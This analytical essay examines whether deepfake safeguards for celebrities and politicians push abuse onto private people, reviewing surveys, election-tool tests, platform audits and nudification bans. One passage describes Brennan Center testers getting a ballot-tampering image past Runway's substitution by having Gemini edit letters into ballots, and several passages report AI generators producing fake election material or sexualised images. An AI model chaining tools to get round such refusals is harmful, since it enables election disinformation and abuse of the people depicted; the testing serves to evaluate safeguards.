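American surveys disagree about how common sexual deepfakes of private people are. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, found that 6 percent of teenagers had been victims and 10 percent knew a victim. In Common Sense Media's survey a year later, about 5 percent of all respondents had seen AI-made sexual content of themselves. But Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* describes a survey of 557 people aged 13 to 18 in which more than a third said that someone had used AI to make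 sexual images of them without their consent.

Victims may not know about a fake, and some won't admit to having been in one. *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* (Fowler) reports that Supreet Mann, who led the Common Sense Media research, thinks its figures may be too low. Samples and questions also vary, so a difference between two surveys may have nothing to do with a change in abuse. For example, *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit ‘Deepfakes.’ Are Schools Prepared?* (Langreo, 2024) reports a Center for Democracy & Technology finding that 40 percent of American high school students knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school. The organisation reported 12 percent in 2025, but that figure covered only sexual deepfakes made without consent, while the earlier one covered deepfakes of any kind.

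Adults also report such abuse. In a survey of more than 7,200 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, 7 percent said they had experienced it since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The rate was 10.2 percent for men and 3.8 percent for women, although women reported worse effects. On the public sites, by contrast, nearly all the victims are women. The difference may be partly because the survey also counted threats to release a fake, which an abuser can make without posting anything.

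#### Private victims before the celebrity safeguards

Many private people were victims before most of the celebrity safeguards began. By July 2020, users of the Telegram bot had publicly shared pictures of about 105,000 women. In October 2023, boys at a New Jersey high school used a nudifier on more than 30 classmates. The Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers who* (2024) describes similar pictures at a Beverly Hills middle school in February 2024. Later that year, sexual deepfakes shared on Telegram affected more than 500 schools and universities in South Korea, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*.

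Thorn's survey also ended early, seven months before Civitai banned models of real people and 18 months before YouTube opened likeness detection to film stars. It ran in 2024, from 7 September to 7 October according to Education Week (2025). ElevenLabs had already begun its list of protected voices, but blocking clones of a politician's voice gives nobody a reason to make fake nude images of a classmate.

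Later safeguards could still have added to abuse that was already common. Thorn's figure of 6 percent in 2024 and Common Sense Media's 5 percent in 2025 show no steep rise, but their survey questions differed too much to rule one out. Researchers could learn more by asking teenagers who admit making fakes whether they first tried to depict someone famous.

### A study that could settle the question

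None of these studies can show whether the same people switched from famous victims to private ones. To test this, researchers need a protection that covers only prominent people and has a known start date. They also need records of whom the same users targeted before and after that date, and a comparison group of similar users whom the protection did not affect.

Researchers could start with the celebrity deepfake sites seized in June and September 2026. Some uploaders probably used the same name on a seized site and on one that stayed open. If archives preserve enough of the seized sites, researchers could follow these uploaders and compare them with others on the open sites who never posted on a seized one. There might be few enough accounts to follow, since just 657 users uploaded more than 95 percent of the videos on MrDeepFakes.

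The comparison might look like this, with invented numbers and 600 uploaders in each group:

| Uploaders | Fakes of private people per uploader per month, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had posted on a seized site | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Had never posted on a seized site | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Subtracting the second group's increase leaves one extra fake per uploader in the first group, or 600 a month in all. If the seizures had prevented 3,000 celebrity fakes a month, the rate of target displacement would be 20 percent.

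If the change in the number of fakes varied across uploaders with a standard deviation of five, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.3. A difference of one fake would then be easy to distinguish from chance variation, but a difference of 0.2 would not.

The result would be more convincing if the two groups had followed similar trends before the seizures, and if the uploaders who had posted the most celebrity fakes were also the ones who switched most to private victims. Researchers would also have to fix one definition of a private person in advance and have people check the software's labels.

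Even a well-run study of the seizures would not show how people respond when a tool refuses to depict a celebrity. An uploader who loses a celebrity site can keep depicting the same actress and post on another site, so he has less reason to change victims than someone whose tool refuses to depict her. An AI company could test the effect of refusals by introducing a register of protected faces for a randomly chosen half of its accounts a few weeks before the other half. It would then compare how often each half tried to depict private people in abusive ways, including the attempts it refused.

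The delay would leave famous people less protected for a few weeks, but companies that introduce features in stages already accept such delays. If the tool already refused to undress anyone, the register would add little protection against sexual fakes, and the experiment would mainly measure other abuse, such as false endorsements or humiliating scenes. Some blocked users would also switch to another tool, where the company couldn't see whom they depicted. To include them, researchers could recruit volunteers from both halves and ask them anonymously which other tools they had used and whom they had depicted.

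## What election safeguards did to political deepfakes

Elections should be a good place to look for displacement because the voting date is known in advance, researchers and reporters watch the candidates closely, and some rules apply only for a set number of days. But most published evidence covers what AI tools refuse or how many fakes appeared. Almost none of it shows what blocked users did next.

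### The promises of 2024

In February 2024 twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to work against AI content that deceptively faked candidates or election officials, or that misled people about how to vote. The accord left each company to decide what to refuse, label or remove. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* noted that month that Congress had passed no law on AI in politics.

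The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which later reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, their running mates and Joe Biden in the month before the November election. The figure counts requests, so a user who reworded a prompt ten times may have added ten to it. It also doesn't separate harmless requests, such as one for a birthday card with Trump on it, from attempts to make propaganda. For part of that month, refused users could also turn to Stability AI, which had not yet tightened its rules.

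The figure is consistent with a large effect or a trivial one. The refusals stopped up to 250 published, deceptive fakes if one refused request in a thousand would have led to one, but only two or three if the share was one in 100,000.

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate in California, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the other cases were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses.

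Kapoor and Narayanan estimated how much it would cost to make something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. The cost was never more than a few hundred dollars. An AI tool's refusal that adds this expense will stop someone making a fake as a joke, but it probably won't stop a campaign. The estimate leaves out speed and volume, though, since a voice actor can't produce a hundred versions in an afternoon.

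### How strict the tools were in 2026

The United States still had no federal law on AI in elections when Americans voted in the midterms on 3 November 2026, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Protection again depended mostly on the companies and the states.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested six image generators that spring, and all of them produced fake election material. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report that when the Brennan Center repeated the tests in October, only OpenAI had made real improvements.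 Its chatbot now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta's generator had become more permissive and produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

One test shows how a user can combine tools. A generator from the video company Runway made a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to change the letters to ballots, which it did. This is an example of tactical displacement, but because the researchers set out to produce it, the test doesn't show how often other people do the same.

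OpenAI was the strictest company, but NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator made false, disparaging pictures of midterm candidates in 80 percent of NewsGuard's tests. This doesn't contradict the Brennan Center's result, because OpenAI's cartoon rule concerns the voting process. A user who couldn't get a realistic picture of ballot fraud might therefore have been able to get one of a candidate in an embarrassing scene.

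| Safeguard | What it blocks | Where a blocked user could go |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's 2024 refusals | Pictures of real politicians | Another generator, or a photo editor |
| ElevenLabs' protected voices | Clones of listed politicians | An unlisted politician, another service or a human impersonator |
| OpenAI's October 2026 rule | Realistic scenes of election interference | Another generator, or fakes of candidates |
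| Meta's disclosure rule for political advertisements | Advertisements that hide their use of AI | Unpaid posts, other platforms or television |
| State laws with an election window | Deceptive fakes published shortly before a vote | Earlier weeks, or fakes with a label |

### Edited footage and false captions

The most obvious substitute for a political deepfake is a "cheap fake", such as slowed-down speech, a misleading cut or an old photograph with a new caption. In one video from the 2024 Indian election, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

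Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, in which cheap fakes (those made without AI) about the 2024 US election were seven times as common as AI-made ones. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common. These ratios show that a blocked user had an easy alternative, but not that anyone switched to it. Cheap fakes are much older than AI safeguards, and most people who made them had probably never tried to make a deepfake.

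To detect a shift, a researcher would need the same ratio from before and after tools became stricter, and no matching ratio for 2026 seems to exist. NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, but EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) points out that the count doesn't establish which were AI-generated. Sorting the 32 claims by how their makers produced the evidence would take a few days.

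Political advertising, by contrast, moved towards AI. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertisements, identified 220 that used AI in the 2026 cycle, with spending of more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project thinks even the new figure is too low, because AI is hard to detect. Some of the increase may reflect closer attention, and spending doesn't measure how deceptive an advertisement is. Still, an increase of more than 2,700 times is hard to reconcile with the idea that safeguards were pushing campaigns back to simple edits and captions.

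Weaker norms may explain part of this growth. In 2025, while running for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake advertisement attacking Zohran Mamdani and soon deleted it (Route Fifty, *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025). By April 2026, public objections had become less of a deterrent, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

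### Local candidates, officials and other countries

If protecting leading politicians pushed fakes onto less prominent ones, leading politicians should have become less common targets. The best-known fakes of 2026 show no sign of that. They depicted Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and the Senate candidates James Talarico and Abdul El-Sayed, among others. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the AI advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed their Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Advertisers trying to defeat a particular opponent have little reason to depict someone else instead.

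But that evidence can't rule out a shift towards local targets. A project that tracks advertising money will find the fakes with the most money behind them, and could miss a fake of a county clerk posted for free in a neighbourhood Facebook group. There appears to be no count of deepfakes of local candidates or election officials that covers both 2024 and 2026. Bode and Groome describe a survey in which officials worried about inaccurate AI content and its effect on public trust, but those worries don't show how often such content appeared.

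Fakes of officials may also have become harder to count. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, the federal cybersecurity agency helped election officials, companies and security agencies share information about threats after 2016. The agency stopped funding the officials' information-sharing centre in 2025, so a fake that would once have reached a national list might now be known only to the county that received it.

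Political fakes sometimes depict private people. In January 2026, a White House account posted a photograph of a protester in Minnesota, altered to darken her skin and show her in tears. The American Prospect describes activists who used AI to "unmask" immigration officers. Neither case looks like displacement, because the protester and the officers were the people the posters wanted to depict.

#### Countries with less monitoring

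Most people who make political deepfakes are unlikely to switch to another country's politicians, since a fake of a Dutch minister wouldn't help someone trying to sway a Senate race in Texas. Switching is more plausible for firms and governments that run influence campaigns in many countries. When ElevenLabs was blocking American and British politicians' voices but not continental European ones, such a group could have turned to elections in continental Europe. Testing this would require counts of voice clones by country before and after the company added each group of politicians, and nobody seems to have published them.

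The closest example from 2026 is a case OpenAI reported in October. It said Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists, rather than impersonate real people, and had tried to place almost 100 of their fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed describes the case as an encouraging catch. An invented reporter is not on any list of protected people, and a small outlet probably checks contributors less carefully than a large one. But nothing in the account suggests that the operatives had first tried to fake someone famous, or that a larger outlet had turned them away.

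### The weeks outside an election window

Some state laws forbid deceptive political deepfakes only for a fixed period before an election. In 2019, Texas made it an offence to create a deceptive deepfake video to harm a candidate or influence an election and have it published within 30 days of the vote. Michigan set a 90-day window in 2023. A campaign could avoid such a law by publishing earlier, which would be temporal displacement.

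These windows allow an unusually clean test. A legislature sets the dates years in advance, so the start of a window isn't a response to a sudden rise in fakes. The law changes overnight, while the candidates and the available tools stay much the same. The windows also open on different dates in different states. In 2026, Michigan's opened in early August and Texas's in early October. If fakes clustered just before each date, a new image generator or a national scandal would be unlikely to explain it.

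A researcher would count new fakes by the day they first appeared and compare states that have a window with states that don't. The comparison is essential because campaigning intensifies as the vote approaches. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) quotes a specialist who expected deceptive uses to increase "particularly closer to the election". Here is an invented example for a 30-day window:

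| Days before the vote | Fakes expected without the law | Fakes in the state with the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 61 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 to 31 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Last 30 | 60 | 25 | −35 |

The law prevented 35 fakes inside the window, but ten extra fakes appeared in the month before the window, so about 29 percent of the prevented fakes moved to an earlier date. The net effect was 25 fewer fakes. If the law had only deterred people, that month would show no increase. With numbers this small, the ten extra fakes could easily be due to chance, so the researcher would have to combine data from several states or elections.

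Michigan's law allows a fake that carries a disclosure, so a campaign might add a label and still release the fake on the planned date. A count that ignored labels would then show no effect, although voters would be better informed. Fakes can also be posted well after they are made. OpenAI introduced its cartoon rule two weeks before the midterms, but anyone who had saved realistic pictures in September could still post them in the last week.

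No published study seems to have made this comparison, though the 220 advertisements in the Wesleyan collection would be a reasonable start. The existing evidence is anecdotal. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, described AI-made advertisements against Talarico in Texas on 22 June, more than three months before the window there opened. Temporal displacement would produce early advertisements like these, but groups also attack candidates in June in states with no such law, and Talarico was in one of the year's most closely watched races.

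### Sexual deepfakes of women in politics

The last possibility is that people switch to another kind of abuse. Someone who can't make a convincing video of a candidate taking a bribe might make a sexual fake of her instead, which may work just as well if the aim is to humiliate her.

In December 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, reported the count of sexual deepfakes of members of Congress mentioned above. Of the 26 members depicted, 25 were women, about one in six of the women then in Congress. That count and Shultz's audit of European parliaments both show a serious problem, but neither has an earlier count made in the same way, so they can't show whether sexual fakes increased after companies restricted political ones.

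The mechanism also looks weak for most of the people whom election safeguards block. A campaign or party committee can't broadcast a sexual fake of its opponent. An anonymous harasser can post one, but ChatGPT wouldn't have made it for him, and he could already use a nudifier before ChatGPT refused to depict candidates.

If election safeguards did push some people from making political deepfakes to making sexual ones, the usual studies of election deepfakes would miss it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the danger of sexual deepfakes but set them aside as a separate problem, which is reasonable for a study of misinformation. The shift would then look like a success in data like theirs, because only the drop in political deepfakes would appear.

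Researchers could check this in the US Senate by comparing women on the ballot with women whose seats aren't up, since only about a third of seats are up for election every two years. Candidates attract more attention of every kind in an election year, so the researchers would need to test whether the gap between the two groups grew more in 2026 than in an earlier election year, when AI tools had fewer restrictions.

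### Two readings of a quiet election

After the 2024 election, most observers agreed that AI had done less damage than they had feared. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that technology and policy experts partly credited safeguards and legislation. Meta had required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, and TikTok had labelled some AI content automatically.

Alternatively, there may never have been much to prevent. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, tracked more than 46,000 news articles and concluded in *Part V* that warnings of AI destabilising democracy were unfounded, because journalists and the public had treated fakes critically. But the articles cover only fakes that reporters noticed, so they provide little evidence about any that fooled people unchallenged. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more convincingly that political misinformation mostly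 reaches people who already agree with it and don't need a convincing video, so more fakes would compete for the same small audience.

If safeguards were the main reason, elections with weaker ones should have gone worse. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI misinformation had much less impact than feared in every country they knew of that had voted in 2024. In India, people used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. This only somewhat favours the second reading, because many of the same companies' tools and rules applied in those countries too.

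The midterms provide stronger evidence because most of the tools that the Brennan Center tested had not become stricter, and campaigns spent heavily on AI advertisements. Yet Javaid (2026) found in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that these ads had not swayed voters, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race. Because a refusal only prevents a fake from being made, it can't explain why one that reached voters failed to persuade them.

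That conclusion has limits, because Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and a post-mortem can't measure the difference. Researchers could measure it by showing the ads to a random half of a sample of voters and asking both halves about the candidate. A win also doesn't rule out other harms. Experts said in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) that the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust.

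Attack advertisements also differ from the fakes that worried people most in 2024, such as the robocall in Biden's cloned voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. A false message about voting only has to deceive people once, on the right day, and recipients have little time to check it. Safeguards may have prevented some of these messages, even if the threat from attack advertisements was exaggerated.

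OpenAI has records that could help decide between the two readings. It could take a random sample of a few thousand refused election prompts, have independent researchers judge how many were meant to deceive, and publish the share. If hardly any were, the refusals prevented little deception, so there was little to displace. If many were, the researchers could search other platforms for pictures matching the refused descriptions. Finding matches would suggest that the users had gone elsewhere, while finding none would be weaker evidence that they had given up, because the search would miss pictures sent to private groups.

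## When protection for some people protects others

In the broadest review of crime prevention studies, benefits spread beyond the protected places and people about as often as crime moved to new ones. Guarding celebrities and candidates could likewise reduce abuse of people who are on nobody's list. This could happen by three routes:

- **Technical:** after a celebrity scandal, a company builds a filter that blocks the same act against anyone.
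- **Institutional:** famous people obtain a tool or a legal right, and a company, court or legislature later opens it to everyone.
- **Behavioural:** people who might make fakes overestimate how far the protection reaches, and stop.

Only the behavioural route is diffusion in the criminologists' strict sense, because it reduces misuse against people the safeguard still doesn't cover. When a filter or tool is extended to everyone, it protects the newly covered people directly. That extension counts as a benefit of protecting celebrities only if it would otherwise have come later or not at all.

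### Microsoft's filter after the Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post got 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the 17 hours before X removed it, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. The images came from 4chan and a Telegram channel, where people were making fakes of celebrities with Designer, a free Microsoft image generator. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that Microsoft then added protections to the tool.

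Microsoft's rules already banned sexual content and intimate images made without consent, whoever they showed. Microsoft didn't explain in its statement what it had changed. VentureBeat said the update targeted images resembling celebrities in explicit scenarios. The best evidence of what changed is a user's complaint, quoted in B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes*, that Kylie Jenner, Zendaya and others were "all just showing generic girls now". So the change protected other famous women as well as Swift. It also seems to have been at least partly person-based, since Designer still drew a woman but no longer the one the user had named.

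A filter on names does little for a private woman, such as a nurse, but a tool that works from names probably posed little threat to her. An image model can draw a star on request because its training data included many captioned pictures of her, but nothing similar for the nurse. To make a fake picture of the nurse, a user needs a tool that accepts her photograph. A filter that checks finished pictures for nudity would protect her there, because it works without identifying her. Microsoft may have strengthened that kind of filter too, but we can't tell from the complaints about faces. Testing Designer before and after the change with photographs of consenting volunteers would have shown whether it did.

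X blocked searches for "Taylor Swift", which hid her fans' ordinary posts along with the fakes and did nothing for any other victim. Its owner, Elon Musk, also announced plans to hire 100 content moderators, who could in principle have helped everyone.

### How X handled reports from unknown victims

An audit published that September tested what happened when the person in the picture wasn't famous. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to make 50 realistic nude images of people who did not exist. They posted the images on X, then reported them while posing as the people shown. They reported 25 under X's rule against non-consensual nudity and the other 25 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice.

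X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours. Three weeks later, it had removed none of the images reported for nudity.

Each group of images came from only five accounts, so the audit is closer to ten independent trials than to 50. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because if the type of report had made no difference, a random division of the ten accounts would have put all five that lost their images in the copyright group only once in 252 times. The audit covered only X, which might have acted faster on a post that many people had seen, since the researchers deliberately kept the audience small.

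X's rule banned nude images of anyone made or shared without consent, yet it protected nobody in the test. The copyright law was legally enforceable, but it only helps people who own the picture, so a woman may have a claim if she took the original photograph herself but not if a colleague took it. Claimants also have to give their full name and address, and many victims can't afford the services that file such claims. A film star is more likely to have a studio or agency that owns the pictures and employs lawyers.

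Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Platforms that don't comply risk a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026). Li, the audit's lead author, told Hindi, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit supports that claim, but it was done before the 48-hour requirement took effect. Repeating it would show whether X now removes the images in time.

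Even platforms that fully complied with a 48-hour removal deadline would often act too late, because attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, according to Li and colleagues. The Swift post reached 45 million views in 17 hours, and X could have met that deadline without removing it any sooner.

The duty also leaves most of the work to victims. Li and other researchers interviewed survivors for a 2026 study and, according to a summary by Fontana and colleagues, found that platforms' reporting processes were often opaque, hostile and ineffective. Survivors still have to search for the images, document and report them, and start again when the images reappear on another site. A celebrity can pay someone to do this, but a tool that does the searching would considerably help everyone else.

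### From film stars to almost any adult

YouTube's likeness detection, which searches new videos for enrolled people's faces, is the clearest example of a tool for celebrities that later opened to others. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, traces it to December 2024, when YouTube announced a partnership with Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and athletes. Access widened in stages over about 17 months, and in May 2026 YouTube began opening the tool to all creators over 18. YouTube has almost no test for who counts as a creator, according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026), so an adult who has never posted a video can probably qualify by opening a channel. The tool still isn't available in every country.

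YouTube's likeness detection has also become stronger. Since August 2026, an enrolled person's claim can block a video completely, though the uploader can dispute it on grounds such as consent, satire or public interest. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice matching in September. Ordinary creators got these improvements as well as celebrities.

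But the people who waited longest for YouTube's detection tool may never find out about fakes posted before they enrolled. YouTube scans each video only once, when someone uploads it. If someone posted a fake of a teacher in April 2026 and she enrolled in June, the tool would never show it to her. It could have found a fake posted the same day of a video maker who had already enrolled.

YouTube told Axios that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal, because most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". This early use doesn't show how much private people need the tool, since a teacher doesn't benefit from a clip that spreads her face the way a creator may by gaining viewers.

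By starting with celebrities, YouTube may have helped private people too, because the agency's clients were willing testers who plainly needed the tool, and this may have sped up its development. But YouTube already had a similar system for finding copied videos, so it might have built a face search for everyone anyway.

Suppose the restricted stage pushed 20 fakes a month onto private people for 17 months, or 340 in all, and the open tool prevents 50 fakes of private people a month. If starting with celebrities brought the open tool forward by a year, it prevented 600 fakes of private people, 260 more than it caused. If it brought the tool forward by only six months, it prevented 300, which is 40 fewer than it caused. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company that starts with famous people should keep the restricted stage short.

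TikTok has also started with prominent people. On 20 November 2026 it announced the global launch of a likeness tool for politicians and accounts with many followers, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). If TikTok moved at YouTube's pace, other adults would get the tool in spring 2028. Starting with a small group lets a company find mistakes before millions of people enrol, but that is a weaker reason for a long delay now that another platform has shown the method can work for ordinary users.

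### Laws that cover any victim

Courts can also extend to other people a right that celebrities established. In India, the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Anil Kapoor sued for misappropriation of personality, meaning the unauthorised use of a person's name, likeness or voice, and won orders against websites carrying deepfakes of them. Such claims usually concern commercial use, which favours people who could sell the use of their likeness. But Open Forum's *The stars look up* explains that the judges also relied on the "right to live with dignity", which isn't limited to celebrities, although few people can afford to sue.

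Minnesota and the European Union have instead banned the tools. Minnesota was the first American state to do so, according to CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law*, and its ban took effect on 1 August 2026. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, which means adding an intimate body part that the original didn't show, realistically enough for a reasonable viewer to believe it is hers. A person is identifiable if she or anyone else can recognise her, whether or not she is famous. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

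xAI's attempt to suspend the law has failed so far. KDHL's *AI Company Fails in Challenge to Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* reports that a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, and that xAI is appealing. The judge found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That decision leaves the law in force during the case but doesn't settle whether it is constitutional.

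The EU ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic sexual or intimate material of any identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

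When negotiators agreed on the ban in May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explained that it would cover not only nudifiers but also AI systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A chatbot that refused to undress celebrities but would undress anyone else would presumably fail this test. The EU has in effect required general-purpose tools to have an act-based safeguard.

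Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

Neither ban seems to be a by-product of protecting celebrities. The Grok scandal preceded the EU's ban, and many of its victims were ordinary women and children. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the measure through the European Parliament, said in *AI Act*, Parliament's press release about the vote, that nudifiers "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". Minnesota's governor spoke of protecting "kids and families". A famous victim more plausibly influenced the TAKE IT DOWN Act. After the Swift images, the White House called on Congress to legislate, and the Act became law 16 months later. That timing is consistent with her case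 having helped everyone, but Congress also had other victims to consider.

### Do would-be fakers overestimate the risk?

To measure the behavioural route, a study would have to find people who could still have made a fake but gave up because they wrongly believed a safeguard covered the victim. The nearest test is probably the study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, which found no significant fall in posting after the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But the Act covers all victims, so the study couldn't compare protected people with unprotected ones or test whether protecting celebrities deters abuse of anyone else.

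Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite 2025 work by Thakur and Rao on warning messages designed to stop people searching for intimate images shared without consent. A search engine could use similar warnings to test whether protecting celebrities also protects other people. It would show a warning to a random half of the people who search for sexual fakes of a celebrity, then compare how often each half went on to search for nudifiers. Fewer nudifier searches in the warned half would be evidence that the protection had spread to others.

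The effect may be small, because people are most likely to overestimate a risk when they have heard of others being punished, and platforms often impose no penalty. A likeness claim on YouTube does not put a strike on the uploader's channel. In Li and colleagues' audit, X temporarily suspended all five accounts reported for copyright and none of those reported for nudity, so anyone who noticed would have learned that infringing a photographer's copyright was riskier than posting a nude fake.

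The people complaining about Designer also told each other which names no longer worked, so anyone who overestimated how much the filter blocked probably wouldn't have done so for long. Publicised arrests may deter misuse more widely than a filter does, because nobody can safely test whom the police will investigate.

### Protecting a list of people or blocking an act

A person-based safeguard protects only the people someone has chosen to put on a list. In a country with 50 million adults, a company could expand its list from 1,000 names to 100,000 and still leave out 99.8 percent of adults. An act-based safeguard doesn't leave people out in this way, because it applies to the act regardless of who is targeted.

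| | Person-based safeguard | Act-based safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A list of protected voices | A block on undressing anyone |
| Who is left out | Everyone not on the list | Nobody, for the acts it covers |
| What a blocked user can try in the same tool | Another victim | A milder or reworded request |
| What the company has to recognise | Who appears in the material | What the user is trying to do |
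| Typical mistake | Refusing a harmless picture of a famous person | Refusing an edit that the person agreed to |

Act-based safeguards have gaps, because users can ask for something just outside the definition. In the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed as abusive, 42 percent of the requests involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, 54 percent involved putting the person in a sexualised outfit, and 15 percent involved changing the fabric or making it more transparent, with some requests falling into several categories. A rule that covered only nudity would have missed many of them. But this gap exposes famous and private people alike, and a company can narrow it for everyone by widening the definition.

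Widening the definition strengthens the main objection to act-based rules, that they block too much. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) argues that the state's ban is broad enough to cover satire, journalism and art, including a *South Park* parody with a fake naked Donald Trump. The ban's list of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so it might even stop someone from asking an AI tool for a picture of herself in a bikini. *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment* (Cortright, 2026) reports that xAI's complaint calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech".

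The statute partly answers this concern. It covers only pictures realistic enough to be believed, which should exclude most cartoons and obvious jokes. It also exempts tools that require substantial skill from the user, so a studio with its own artists could probably still make the parody, but a satirist without those skills could not. The objection about swimsuits seems right, though legislators could meet it by narrowing the list of body parts and still aim to protect everyone.

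Person-based safeguards also block harmless material, and they may be worse for satire, because satirists mostly want to depict famous people. For example, a tool that refuses to depict a senator can't show the senator in a clown costume, which a tool that only refuses to undress people would allow. Li warned that the 48-hour removal duty could similarly take down other material along with the abuse, since a hurried platform has little reason to defend a lawful picture.

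Adults who want sexual images of themselves, or who agree to let someone else make them, have a different complaint, that a ban can block images they consent to. Minnesota's law has no exception for consent, but the EU's does, which shows that a ban can protect every victim without forbidding what adults agree to. However, a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and a user can lie about it. A company could compare the photograph with a live video of the user, much as ElevenLabs compares voices, and then delete both. If the picture showed someone else, that person would have to complete the check. Some adults would dislike this, and some companies would find it easier to refuse every such request. Refusals would be a real loss to consenting adults, but a smaller harm than the one the rule prevents.

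Neither kind of safeguard works on open-weight models once people have downloaded them. This limits what any company's rules can achieve, but it gives no reason to prefer a list of names. Minnesota's exemption for skilled users might cover someone who sets up such a model himself. It wouldn't cover a website that runs the model and asks the customer only for a photograph, and casual users mostly depend on such sites.

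Poor enforcement is a more serious weakness. Sherman (2026), who campaigns against nudify apps, points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple's policies already prohibited disguised nudifiers before it explicitly banned them in October. A rule that covers everyone does no good if nobody enforces it, while a short list that a company checks carefully would at least protect the people on it.

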